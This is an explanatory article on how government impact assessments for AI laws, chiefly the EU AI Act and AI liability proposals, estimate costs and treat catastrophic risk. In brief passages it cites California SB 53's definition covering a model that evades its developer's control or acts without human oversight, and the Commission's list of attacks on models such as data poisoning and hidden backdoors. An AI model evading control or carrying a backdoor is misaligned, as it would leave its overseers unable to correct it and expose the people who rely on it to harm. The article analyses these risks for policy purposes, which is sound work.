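# Impact assessments for AI legislation and their treatment of catastrophic risk

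## What these assessments are and how they can treat a catastrophe

An impact assessment is an official document in which a government estimates the effects of a proposed law or rule before adopting it. The government describes the problem, lists the options, including changing nothing, and estimates what each would cost and achieve. In the United States this became a general duty in 1981, when President Reagan told agencies to regulate only where the economic benefits outweigh the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, 2026). The European Union, the United Kingdom and California have their own versions, and all four have written such documents about rules for artificial intelligence.

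Most rules that go through this process deal with harms that have been recorded, such as road deaths or dirty air. Analysts know roughly how often these harms occur, so they can estimate how much a rule would prevent. Some AI laws are meant to prevent events that have never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Analysts can fairly easily estimate the hours a company will spend complying with such a law, but the value of possibly preventing a disaster is much harder to estimate.

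### How the calculation runs

Every estimate starts from a baseline, the assumed future without the rule. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual for its own analysts, shows why the baseline matters with the example of a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If people drive as much as before, emissions fall by about 10%. If they drive 20% more, emissions end up about 8% higher than today. For a rule against catastrophes, the baseline includes the chance of a catastrophe without the rule, even if unstated. The Commission asks analysts to bear "plausible surprise events" in mind, but concedes that they are hard to quantify because they do not follow from past trends.

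Analysts next estimate costs, starting with compliance cost, which is what regulated firms spend to meet the requirements beyond what they would have spent anyway. It covers changes to products and processes, reporting and record-keeping, and fees. If a safety test costs a developer €1 million, and the developer would have done 60% of the work without any law (the business-as-usual share), only €400,000 counts as compliance cost. Analysts then add what public authorities spend on enforcement and, where they can, indirect costs such as higher prices or lost innovation.

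Benefits include cost savings and better-functioning markets, but also health, safety and a cleaner environment, which have no market price. Economists monetise these (express them in money) by looking at what people pay in related markets, such as how much less a house costs beside a noisy road, or by asking people in surveys what they would pay. The Commission accepts that some significant effects cannot sensibly be monetised, and wants those shown in physical units or described in words. It says most of its assessments combine monetary values, other numbers and qualitative judgement.

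Costs tend to come early and benefits late, so analysts discount: they shrink later amounts to their worth in today's money. The result is the net present value,

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the yearly discount rate, and the sum runs over the life of the rule. In the toolbox's worked example, option A costs €10 million now and returns €2.5 million in each of the next four years. It pays back exactly what it cost, yet at a 3% rate its net present value is minus €0.71 million. Option B costs €5 million and returns €1.5 million a year, for a net present value of plus €0.58 million, so B wins.

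The Commission recommends a discount rate of 3% a year after inflation. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, long used 3.5%, falling to 3.0% after thirty years and 2.5% after seventy-five. The documentation for a software package, *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives*, dates a revision of that schedule to October 2026. When the US budget office proposed 1.7% in 2023, Viscusi recommended a higher rate in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*. The choice of rate matters a great deal for distant harms. A billion in damage a century from now counts as about 52 million today at 3%, and about 185 million at 1.7%. The choice matters much less for a disaster that might come within ten years, since a harm ten years away keeps about three quarters of its value at 3%.

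### Who must write what

Governments differ in which documents they require, and some of the documents leave out benefits to society, such as deaths prevented, by design.

| Document | Who writes it | Must it count benefits to society? |
|---|---|---|
| EU impact assessment | European Commission | Yes, in money where feasible |
| UK impact assessment | The department proposing the measure | Yes, in money where feasible |
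| California fiscal analysis of a bill | Legislative committee staff | No, only effects on public budgets |
| California assessment of a major regulation | The agency proposing the regulation | Yes |
| US federal regulatory analysis | The agency proposing the rule | Yes, for significant rules |
| US paperwork estimate | The agency demanding the information | No, only the time and money spent answering |

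In its 2021 guidelines, the European Commission tells its departments to quantify costs and benefits "wherever feasible, relevant and proportionate". The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent quality-control body set up by the Commission, then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department must submit an amended assessment.

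Many proposals never reach that stage. The campaign group ClientEarth (2026), quoting the European Parliament's research service, reports that only 18 of 80 ordinary legislative proposals since December 2024 came with an impact assessment. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), published in April, the European Commission promised assessments for more proposals, each concentrating on a "matrix of key impacts" drawn up at the start. In cases of extreme urgency, staff may instead publish a shorter analysis up to three months after the proposal. Another campaign group, The Good Lobby, objects in *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) that the definition of urgency is broad enough to let officials drop assessments whenever it suits them. The matrix might force officials to consider an unlikely catastrophe, or it might let them exclude it from the assessment at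 the outset.

The European Parliament and the EU's member governments, meeting in the Council, can rewrite a proposal after the Commission has assessed it, and no Commission procedure can ensure that their changes are assessed too. According to the Commission, neither institution assesses its own amendments in practice, and the Council has never done so. A requirement added during negotiations can therefore become law without any official estimate of what it costs or prevents.

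British departments follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the government's general guide to weighing costs, benefits and risks, which the Treasury reissued in a much shorter form in February 2026. Under the separate framework for regulation, a department sends an early-stage "options assessment" to the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent watchdog. The UK government's *Sending an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee for scrutiny* then requires a final impact assessment for Parliament unless the effect is smaller than £10 million in either direction. According to the OECD, that threshold refers to the yearly net direct cost to business, and measures made through primary legislation also need a full assessment. Business costs therefore largely determine whether a final assessment is necessary, although the framework also calls for departments to consider wider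 effects when they write one.

The watchdog, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), notes in a July 2026 opinion on planning committees that its "fit for purpose" rating depends only on the case for acting, the choice of options and the justification for the preferred one. A department can therefore earn the rating even if its estimate of benefits is weak.

In California, when a bill would cost the state money, staff of the legislature's appropriations committees write a fiscal analysis, which estimates things like new posts, court time and lost revenue. It leaves out most private costs and benefits. An agency that writes a major regulation, meaning one with an economic impact above $50 million in a year, must prepare a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, on which the state's Department of Finance comments. The state's Government Code requires the agency to assess, among other things,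 benefits to the health, safety and welfare of residents. A statute on the most capable AI models can therefore pass with less economic analysis than a regulation that an agency later writes under it.

Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires US federal agencies to adopt a rule only on a reasoned determination that its benefits "justify its costs". The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, reviews the analysis. Livermore (2022) writes in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that OIRA can only react to what agencies send it, so nobody has to analyse a rule that no agency has proposed. He thinks inaction is much more likely than rash action to make catastrophes worse, so he proposes a dedicated review led by OIRA. The duty to weigh benefits has also weakened. Fraas and colleagues write that since January 2025 the administration has told agencies to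 repeal or pare back rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to benefits and costs.

Paperwork estimates are much narrower. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants information from ten or more people or firms must estimate the hours and money they will spend supplying it. The agency must also explain why it needs the information, but it does not have to put a value on the harm the information might prevent.

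### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of an event that causes mass death or very large damage, up to human extinction. A law needs a more precise definition, and California's legislature has twice written one.

Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". According to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version defined this as including mass casualties, for which the bill gave no number, caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting on its own in ways that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did the same. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted.

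Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, does give a number. According to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

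- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

Both definitions set a minimum level of harm but no maximum. An accident that kills 51 people therefore falls into the same legal category as the death of everyone alive, which is about 160 million times larger counting only lives lost.

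To include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum they assign to preventing one expected death, derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay €35 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay €3.5 million to prevent one death on average. This is roughly the figure the European Commission quotes from an OECD review of such studies. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis (2026) illustrates the calculation with an imaginary policy that costs industry A$24 million over nine years and prevents 24 deaths. At a 7% discount rate and just under A$6 million per death, the net present value is about A$86 million. The method suits small risks spread over many people but gives strange results for extinction. At €3.5 million each, eight billion deaths would be valued at €28 quadrillion,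 a sum nobody could pay because it is more than two hundred times what the world produces in a year. Even that sum omits all the future lives that extinction would prevent, as Livermore notes. Some economists therefore model directly what a society would be willing to pay to lower such a risk.

### Omitted, named, bounded, valued

A hypothetical assessment covers a rule that would cost firms 10 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would do 1 billion in damage. Over ten years at a 3% discount rate, the costs come to about 85 million in today's money.

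If the analysts *omit* the disaster altogether, the document shows a loss of 85 million, and a reader would have no idea why anyone proposed the rule.

They have *named* it if they mention the disaster without a figure, for example by saying that the rule may also make severe incidents less likely. This is more honest, and it can be reasonable to stop there when any number would be a guess. But an effect without a figure adds nothing to the total, which is still minus 85 million, so anyone who quotes only the total is in effect valuing the disaster at zero.

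A *bounded* harm has a minimum, a maximum or a break-even figure. The analysts might argue that the rule lowers the yearly chance of disaster by somewhere between 0.2 and 4 percentage points. The expected benefit is then between 2 million and 40 million a year, and the net present value lies between minus 68 million and plus 256 million. Or they can skip the guess and work out the break-even probability, the reduction in the chance of harm at which benefits equal costs:

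yearly cost ÷ size of the harm = 10 million ÷ 1 billion = 1 percentage point a year.

The harm is *valued* when the analysts commit to an estimate. If they think the rule cuts the yearly chance from 5% to 3%, its benefit is 20 million a year and its net present value is plus 85 million. If they think it cuts the chance by only half a percentage point, the net present value is about minus 43 million. The result depends on a probability that analysts cannot get from accident records, which is presumably why an agency might prefer to stop at the break-even figure.

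Break-even figures are easy to misread, though. One percentage point is the size of the *reduction*, so the yearly risk has to be at least that large to begin with. If the yearly chance of disaster without the rule is 0.5%, even a rule that worked perfectly would not pay for itself. The result also depends heavily on the assumed size of the harm. The invented disaster is set at SB 53's property-damage threshold, so it is about the smallest event that would qualify on damage alone. If the harm were $100 billion instead, the same rule would break even at 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand each year. An analyst who can assume a large enough disaster can justify almost any rule, so the figure is only as reliable as the argument for the size of the harm.

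## The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a single law for AI systems in every sector of the economy, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Commission had no earlier law of this kind to learn from. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had commissioned, looked at policies in seven countries and found that no country had yet attempted a comprehensive framework. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021, SWD(2021) 84) took its cost figures from this study.

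The Commission estimated that complying with the Act would cost developers of high-risk systems between €100 million and €500 million in 2025. It gave no figure for the harm the law would prevent, and the main document contains nothing about catastrophic risk. The British government reused the assessment's unit costs in 2023, and trade groups and think tanks argued over the totals for years.

### The five options

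The baseline was a future without any EU law specific to AI, in which the Commission would keep updating its product-safety rules and encouraging voluntary codes. The Commission compared five options with it:

- **Option 1:** a voluntary EU label for trustworthy AI.
- **Option 2:** separate laws for particular uses, such as facial recognition in public places.
- **Option 3:** one law with binding requirements for high-risk systems, bans on a few practices, and a duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes.
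- **Option 3+:** the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk.
- **Option 4:** the binding requirements of option 3 for every AI system, however harmless.

The Commission chose option 3+, which classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use. An AI component that keeps a product such as a lift or a medical device safe is high-risk if the product already needs an outside safety check. Other systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are high-risk if their use appears on a list in the law. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

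The Commission used different baselines for costs and benefits. It calculated costs as if national governments would pass no AI laws, but counted the avoidance of conflicting national laws as a benefit. The Commission thought governments probably would pass such laws, and that firms might then face similar or higher costs from 27 conflicting sets of rules. If costs were measured against that scenario, the Act's extra cost would be lower than the published figure and might even be negative.

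### From working hours to €500 million

Renda led a team from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for pricing paperwork and other regulatory duties. An analyst breaks each requirement into tasks, estimates how long each task takes, and multiplies by a wage:

cost of a requirement = Σ (hours for each task × hourly wage).

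The hours came from a 2018 reference table by Germany's Normenkontrollrat, which advises the German government on red tape. The wage was the EU statistical office's figure for the information and communication sector. At an illustrative wage of €30 an hour, a cost of €4,390 would equal about 146 hours, or nearly four weeks of one person's work.

The calculation is for an average AI system, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop. The Commission estimated costs of €2,763 for the data requirement, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information for users. The total is €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000.

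The Commission then subtracted the business-as-usual share of the cost, because not all of the work is new. For example, a developer that already tests its software can add a test for discrimination to the same run. The Commission judged that about two thirds of the cost would remain by 2025, or €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It based this on an expected "steep learning curve" and gave no data from firms.

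The remaining steps turn a cost per system into a total for the EU. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation without rounding.

| Step | Commission's figure | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Three requirements, per system | about €10,000 | €10,780 |
| Two thirds of that, after business as usual | €6,000–7,000 | €7,187 |
| As a share of €170,000 | 4–5% | 4.2% |
| Applied to €65 billion of AI investment in 2025 | about €3 billion | €2.75 billion |
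| High-risk systems only (5–15%) | €100–500 million | €137–412 million |

The arithmetic is roughly correct, and the rounding matters much less than the assumptions. €6,000 to €7,000 is 3.5% to 4.1% of €170,000, so "4–5%" is a little high, but the final range is wide enough to cover the difference.

The total depends partly on the size of the market. The Commission had two forecasts of EU investment in 2025, about €30 billion and about €65 billion, and used the larger. Both assume that Europe keeps 22% of the world market. With the smaller forecast, the unrounded total falls to between €63 million and €190 million.

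The estimated total compliance cost rises as the assumed average price of an AI system falls. Multiplying total investment by 4.2% is equivalent to counting systems and applying a fixed compliance cost to each high-risk one. At €170,000 each, €65 billion buys about 382,000 systems, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. If the average system cost €340,000, the same money would buy half as many, and the total compliance cost would halve. The Commission acknowledged that real systems range from very cheap to very expensive. This range matters for individual developers because a cost of €7,000 is 35% of the budget for a €20,000 tool but less than 0.1% of the budget for a €10 million one.

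The most important figure is the share of AI applications classed as high-risk. The Commission reasoned that this share should be "no more than 5% to 15%" because the category covers exceptional circumstances. Each extra percentage point adds roughly €30 million to the estimated cost. The Commission also multiplied an investment total by this share of applications, which is correct only if high-risk systems cost about as much to build as other systems. Critics later disputed the share, and one think tank put the Act's total cost at €31 billion.

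The Commission thought its own figure was too high because companies building sensitive systems would take above-average care even without a law. That may be right, but sensitive systems may also need more hours than average to meet each requirement, and the Standard Cost Model assumes the same hours per requirement for every system.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million "by 2025". This covers only one year's new systems, since the calculation uses investment in 2025 alone, but the wording is easily misread as a running total. The main document gives no total over several years and no net present value.

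### Costs outside the headline

The headline cost estimate covers three of the five requirements. The robustness and accuracy requirement would cost €10,733 per system, almost as much as those three together. The Commission left it out, arguing that developers have to make their products work anyway, so only firms that neglect normal practice would pay. In effect, it assumed that 100% of this cost was business as usual, which firms would bear without the Act.

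This assumption is fairly convincing for accuracy, since customers notice when a product gives wrong answers. It is less convincing for resistance to deliberate attack, which customers cannot easily check. In its description of the problem, the Commission itself complained that developers had no established standards for AI cybersecurity. If every developer already does the work, the requirement costs nothing, but the Commission then can't count the safety gain from robust systems as a benefit of the law. If half of high-risk developers had to do all of this work from scratch, the total would rise by about €100 million to €310 million.

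Human oversight costs €7,764 per system, or €5,000 to €8,000 a year, about a tenth of one full-time job. The Commission left this out of its total because users pay it rather than developers. Society still bears the cost, and it recurs. If each of the 19,000 to 57,000 high-risk systems had one user who needed such oversight, users would spend about €150 million to €450 million a year, as much again as the headline total. Some uses would need no oversight, while some systems would have hundreds of users, so the true figure could be well below or far above that. All five requirements together cost €29,277, or 17% of the price of the average system, before any deduction for what companies would do anyway.

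Developers would also have to show that they comply. For most high-risk systems they could check their own compliance, and the Commission assigned no cost to this. An independent assessor would check AI components of products that already need outside checks, and systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Reviewing the documents for each system would take the assessor one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. Auditing the developer's quality-management system would cost another €1,000 to €2,000 a day.

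The Commission put the cost of the document review at 2–5% of development cost, which would total €1 billion to €3 billion if every AI system needed it. Assuming that 5% of systems would, it estimated a total of about €100 million. In its summary, however, it applied the 2–5% to all investment in high-risk AI, even though most high-risk systems would not undergo outside assessment.

These costs would be hardest on small firms. The average small or medium-sized enterprise in the EU adds about €174,000 of value a year, and a firm with fewer than ten employees about €69,000. One high-risk system could cost a very small developer around a tenth of its yearly value added, before paying for any outside assessment. The Commission planned to offer such firms free advice, test facilities and supervised trials, but accepted that these would not fully offset the cost. For comparison, it cited a survey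 in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 in their first year under the EU's data-protection law.

The Commission expected public authorities to need 1 to 25 full-time staff in each member state, plus about ten people at EU level. At most, this is 675 national officials across 27 countries to supervise AI in recruitment, policing, medicine, transport and many other areas. Data-protection authorities in large member states already had 150 to 250 staff each. The Commission's estimate looks low, and the Commission did not convert it into euros.

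### Benefits in words and plus signs

The Commission described the law's benefits in a few pages but did not quantify any of them. It argued that the law would reduce deaths, injuries and material damage because more systems would have to meet requirements designed for AI. It also argued that better documentation would help people enforce their rights in court, that checks before sale would push developers to fix problems at the design stage, and that greater public trust would increase demand for AI.

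The draft that the Commission sent to its Regulatory Scrutiny Board was more explicit about which benefits could not be quantified. A table from that draft, printed in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), lists "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable", and trust, legal certainty and higher uptake of AI as "Not directly quantifiable". According to a note under the table, the first label means that a calculation is impossible, and the second that it would be possible with much more data or many assumptions.

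The large sums on the benefit side of the published document all concern economic growth. The Commission cited an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. It did not use this estimate to compare the options, which was probably wise. The GDP gain is almost 600 times the upper estimate of compliance costs, so including it would have made nearly any version of the law seem worthwhile.

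To choose between the options, the Commission scored each from 0 (no better than the baseline) to +++ (much better). The table gives these scores in words.

| Criterion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 3+ | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe and respects rights | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Legal certainty | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Better |
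| Enforcement | No better | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Single market | Partly better | Partly better | Better | Much better | Effective |
| Cost-effective? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportionate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission scored the options with plus signs, which can rank them but cannot show whether any option is worth its cost. A "much better" on safety might mean ten lives saved a year or ten thousand. The choice between options 3+ and 4 depends on how the criteria are weighed against each other, and the assessment gives no rule for doing this. Option 4 scored best on safety and rights, the objective the Commission listed first, but was rejected because of its cost, about €3 billion a year for compliance and another €1 billion to €3 billion for verification. The Commission wrote that this spending would bring "no or only small additional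 benefits", although it had said a few pages earlier that it expected the safety benefits of option 4 to be higher.

### The harms the Commission had in mind

The Commission based its case for acting on six problems. Two were risks to people's safety and violations of their fundamental rights. The other four were authorities' lack of powers or expertise to enforce existing law, legal uncertainty for businesses, public mistrust, and diverging national rules.

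Its safety risks were of four main sorts:

- **Biased data.** An image-recognition tool trained mostly on one part of the population may misdiagnose patients from another.
- **Edge cases.** The vision system of a self-driving car may fail in an unexpected road situation and endanger passengers and pedestrians.
- **Side effects.** An industrial robot built to maximise the work rate in a workshop may damage property or hurt someone in a situation its designers did not foresee.
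- **Attacks on the model.** Someone may put stickers on a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed sign, corrupt the training data, copy a model to prepare further attacks, or use a hidden backdoor to get in.

The Commission added that some systems change after they go on sale, while existing safety checks assume a product that stays the same.

The robot does what its designers asked, but causes harm because they left something out of the instructions. The Commission referred readers to the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for this group of risks. Russell has argued for years that the same mistake in a far more capable system could be disastrous for humanity, but the Commission did not make that argument.

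Nearly all of the assessment's safety examples involve one victim or a few. The most serious example is software that runs critical utilities, for which the Commission mentioned "severe safety consequences" without describing them. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the main document. The Commission used "systemic" to describe biases in data. It used "general-purpose" to describe both AI as a technology, like electricity, and the scoring of citizens by public authorities. "Large scale" refers to that scoring and to the spread of AI through business. The Commission came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in its introduction, where it said that a developer or operator might deliberately use AI to manipulate people's choices or "altogether disable human agency, control and intermediation". It said this could seriously damage rights and human safety, and then discussed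 manipulation, mainly of children and other vulnerable people.

Renda and colleagues looked slightly further ahead, listing protection against a lasting fall in the living standards of future generations among the rights that AI might affect. The Commission did not include this in its comparison of options.

The Commission's assessment mentioned serious accidents but not catastrophes, as those terms are used here. The omission isn't surprising for April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few governments were discussing AI as a source of mass casualties.

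The structure of the law also left little room for catastrophic risk. The Commission wanted developers to certify each high-risk system for a specific intended purpose, so that an assessor could test how well it served that purpose. No commercial product is intended to help someone build a biological weapon, so a test of intended purpose would not measure that risk. A model that can write poems, software and laboratory protocols has no single purpose to certify, and it might never be classified as high-risk.

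The Commission's ten criteria for deciding which uses are high-risk could have covered catastrophic risks. They include how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect and whether it could be reversed, and a catastrophe would score as high as possible on all three. Others are how widely a system is used and whether it has already caused harm or "significant concerns". The Commission applied the criteria to a pool of existing and proposed uses, starting with 132 that an international standards body had collected. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models without a separate impact assessment.

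### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed the assessment twice. The Commission department in charge submitted a first draft in November 2020, and the Board gave a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December.

The Board found three main faults in the draft. It did not explain how the Act would fit with separate plans for rules on liability for harm from AI. It described the legal form of the options but gave little detail on their content, and it left some options out. It also did not show how large the costs would be for the systems the law would regulate, or whether those costs would keep small firms out of the market.

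In its more searching requests, the Board asked on what basis the department had chosen the four practices to prohibit. It asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks when the draft attributed the problem to systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly changing. It also asked how a list of high-risk uses that the Commission could keep amending would give businesses legal certainty, whether developers might move risky applications out of Europe, and what success would look like.

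The department submitted a new draft in February 2021, and the Board approved it. The published version shows many of the changes. The European Commission added a table of the options it had rejected, such as a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and explained how the liability rules would follow. It also listed indicators for judging the law later, including the number of serious incidents in each field of use.

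In its second opinion, a month before publication, the Board had one remaining objection, to the cost figures. It wrote that the report "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and does not give their sources. It asked for an annex with the method and sources, and for a detailed discussion of where and why the figures differed from those in the supporting study.

The Board did not scrutinize benefits as closely as costs. In its two opinions, it noted the estimated costs and benefits but did not question the label "Not quantifiable", ask how much harm the law might prevent, or suggest that the department consider rare and very severe events. It is odd that the Board objected to an unexplained cost of €7,000 but not to an empty benefits column. Costs may have been easier to challenge because there were figures to question.

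### Were the Commission's reasons good enough?

The Commission gave three reasons for leaving so much unquantified. It said the scale of risks to fundamental rights is hard to measure, reliable evidence of harm from AI is scarce, and it could not give a precise estimate of total costs because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

The unfinished list of high-risk uses is the weakest justification for not estimating how many systems the law would cover. Parliament and the national governments can change any proposal, but the Commission still has to assess the version it proposes. It had already screened its pool of uses and drawn up an initial list to attach to the law. It could have estimated, at least roughly, how many systems on the market matched that list, or published a total for each of several possible lists. Instead, it inferred the share of AI systems that would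 be high-risk from the idea that high-risk uses should be exceptional. That idea reflects what the Commission intended and is little evidence of how many recruitment tools, credit-scoring systems and medical devices companies were building.

The difficulty of pricing rights is a much better reason. Nobody has a good way to put a monetary value on a fair hearing for a job applicant, and asking people what they would pay to avoid discrimination seems to miss the point of having a right. The Commission came close to saying it did not want a price. It gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its developer doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. In that case, it wrote, the right prevails over the loss of economic activity. On this view, the law sets a limit, and cost figures are useful only for finding the cheapest way to respect it.

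But the Commission did not hold to this view consistently. It expected that option 4 might protect all the rights it had examined better than option 3, and one of its objections was the burden on businesses. This was a trade-off between rights and money, made without saying how much of either was at stake. (It also argued that the burden could stop people from developing low-risk systems that help protect rights, such as tools for detecting bias, which is a more principled objection.)

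The Commission should not have put safety in the same row as rights, because safety allows a simple break-even calculation. Compliance and verification under option 3+ would cost between €200 million and €600 million for one year's new systems. At the €3.5 million per death that the Commission's own manual now gives, the safety benefits alone would cover this cost if those systems caused about 60 to 170 fewer deaths over their lifetimes. Adding the users' oversight costs would raise that number, while counting injuries or any value for rights would lower it.

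The same method supports the Commission's decision to reject option 4. Extending the requirements to all AI would cost an additional €3.4 billion to €5.8 billion. To justify this through lives saved, the law would have to prevent roughly 1,000 to 1,700 deaths from each year's low-risk systems. That is very hard to believe of spam filters, shopping recommendations and warehouse planning. The Commission probably chose correctly between the two options, and it could have shown this with figures it already had.

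Scarce evidence is a fair reason for not giving a best estimate of deaths prevented, though it does not rule out a break-even figure. It also partly explains why the assessment leaves out catastrophes. To improve the evidence, the Commission planned for developers to report serious incidents and for national authorities to count them by field of use, and it would review the law five years after the law began to apply. These records would make it much easier to value misdiagnoses or robot accidents in the next assessment, but a count of past incidents would help little in estimating the risk of a first catastrophe.

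## The European assessments of liability for harm from AI

The AI Act sets conditions that AI systems must meet before they go on sale. Some systems will still cause harm, and liability law determines who pays for it. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability laws, each with its own impact assessment. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue anyone whose fault led an AI system to harm them. The new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985, requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products even if nobody was careless.

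Liability can also prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. This makes it relevant to catastrophic risk, but the incentive is limited because a company can't pay out more than it and its insurers have.

### The options for AI liability

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on AI liability gives the example of a street-cleaning robot that fails to recognise a colourful pram in front of a similarly patterned banner and injures the baby. The cause might be an error in the robot's vision software, a missed update, an inattentive supervisor or someone tampering with the sensors. Under most national laws, the parents must prove that a particular person was at fault and that this fault caused the accident. If nobody can explain why the robot kept moving, the parents will probably lose or decide not to sue.

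The Commission compared three options with a baseline of no EU action:

- **Option 1:** ease the burden of proof. Courts could order companies to disclose the records that the AI Act makes them keep on high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant rule of the Act, the court would presume that the breach caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise. Victims would not have to explain the inner workings of any AI system.
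- **Option 2:** option 1, plus strict liability (liability without fault) for businesses that operate certain dangerous AI systems, such as autonomous drones, possibly with compulsory insurance.
- **Option 3:** option 1 now, and a later review of whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance.

Options 1 and 3 each scored 24 points on the Commission's criteria, and option 2 scored 21. Option 2 scored lower mainly because the Commission thought it was too early to say which technologies needed strict liability. The Commission chose option 3 over option 1 partly because the European Parliament had asked for strict liability, and option 3's promised review went some way towards meeting that request.

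### From the burden of proof to €1.1 billion

The Commission had no court cases to learn from, because most of the AI systems it was worried about were not yet on the market. It therefore estimated the effect on sales instead of the effect on victims. It reasoned that unclear and differing national laws discourage companies from selling AI abroad, and that people are less willing to use AI if they doubt they would be compensated for harm. It expected common rules on proof to reduce both problems and so enlarge the market.

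To put a figure on this, the Commission took the two forecasts of the EU's AI market from its assessment of the AI Act. It then estimated what share of AI in each sector was exposed to liability problems, using a survey of companies and a judgement about whether AI in that sector could cause harm. The shares ran from 22% in oil and gas to 42% in healthcare. The exposed market in 2025 came to €10.2 billion or €21.3 billion, about a third of the total. Finally, the Commission assumed that option 1 would make this exposed market 5% bigger:

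€10.2 billion × 5% = €510 million, and €21.3 billion × 5% = €1.07 billion.

It published this as a gain of roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion.

The 5% comes from a study the Commission ordered from the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that common liability rules would raise cross-border trade by 5–7% for six kinds of product, including autonomous vehicles, warehouse robots and robotic lawnmowers. The Commission called its use of this estimate conservative. It did pick the bottom of the range, but it applied the percentage to domestic sales as well as cross-border trade, and to every sector instead of six products. Companies that sell only at home gain little from having the same rules abroad, so including domestic sales probably inflates the result.

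Deloitte's estimate was also for packages that included strict liability, which option 1 does not. The Commission argued that most of the gain comes from legal certainty, which option 1 would provide too. That may be true, but it means the Commission's figures can't show whether strict liability would have added anything.

Deloitte had little evidence to work with. Few companies answered its survey, and almost none could say what legal uncertainty was costing them.

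Even if the 5% is right, a bigger AI market does not necessarily benefit society. If a hospital spends €1 million on diagnostic software instead of staff, the AI market grows by €1 million, but patients gain only if the software is more useful than the staff would have been. The Commission's research centre came closer to measuring a benefit in a separate study of robotic vacuum cleaners. It added up buyers' gains, sellers' profits and the compensation paid to injured third parties, and estimated a total gain of €30 million to €54 million.

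### What insurers would charge

If victims win more cases, companies have to pay more compensation. The Commission assumed that most companies would be insured, so it used the rise in premiums to estimate the extra cost.

| Step | Low estimate (€ million) | High estimate (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of €42 billion in yearly liability premiums | 10.67 | 32.21 |
| Doubled, because insurers lack data on AI accidents | 21.34 | 64.42 |
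| One third, because proof is not a problem in every case | 7.11 | 21.47 |
| A 15% rise under option 1 | 1.07 | 3.22 |
| Multiplied by five, for growth in AI by 2025 | 5.35 | 16.1 |

The first row assumes that AI's share of liability premiums equals its share of the economy. The Commission printed that share as 0.002% to 0.007%, which is ten times too small, but the amounts in euros match the correct percentages.

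The calculation is simpler than it looks, because its four later steps together halve the first row (2 × ⅓ × 0.15 × 5 = ½). The estimate is therefore half of what AI firms would have paid in 2020 if a euro of AI business were as risky as a euro of any other business. None of the steps uses data on AI accidents.

The result is still so small that large errors would hardly matter. An extra €16 million is 0.04% of all liability premiums. Under option 2 the rise would be €9 million to €27 million, or €12 million to €38 million with compulsory insurance.

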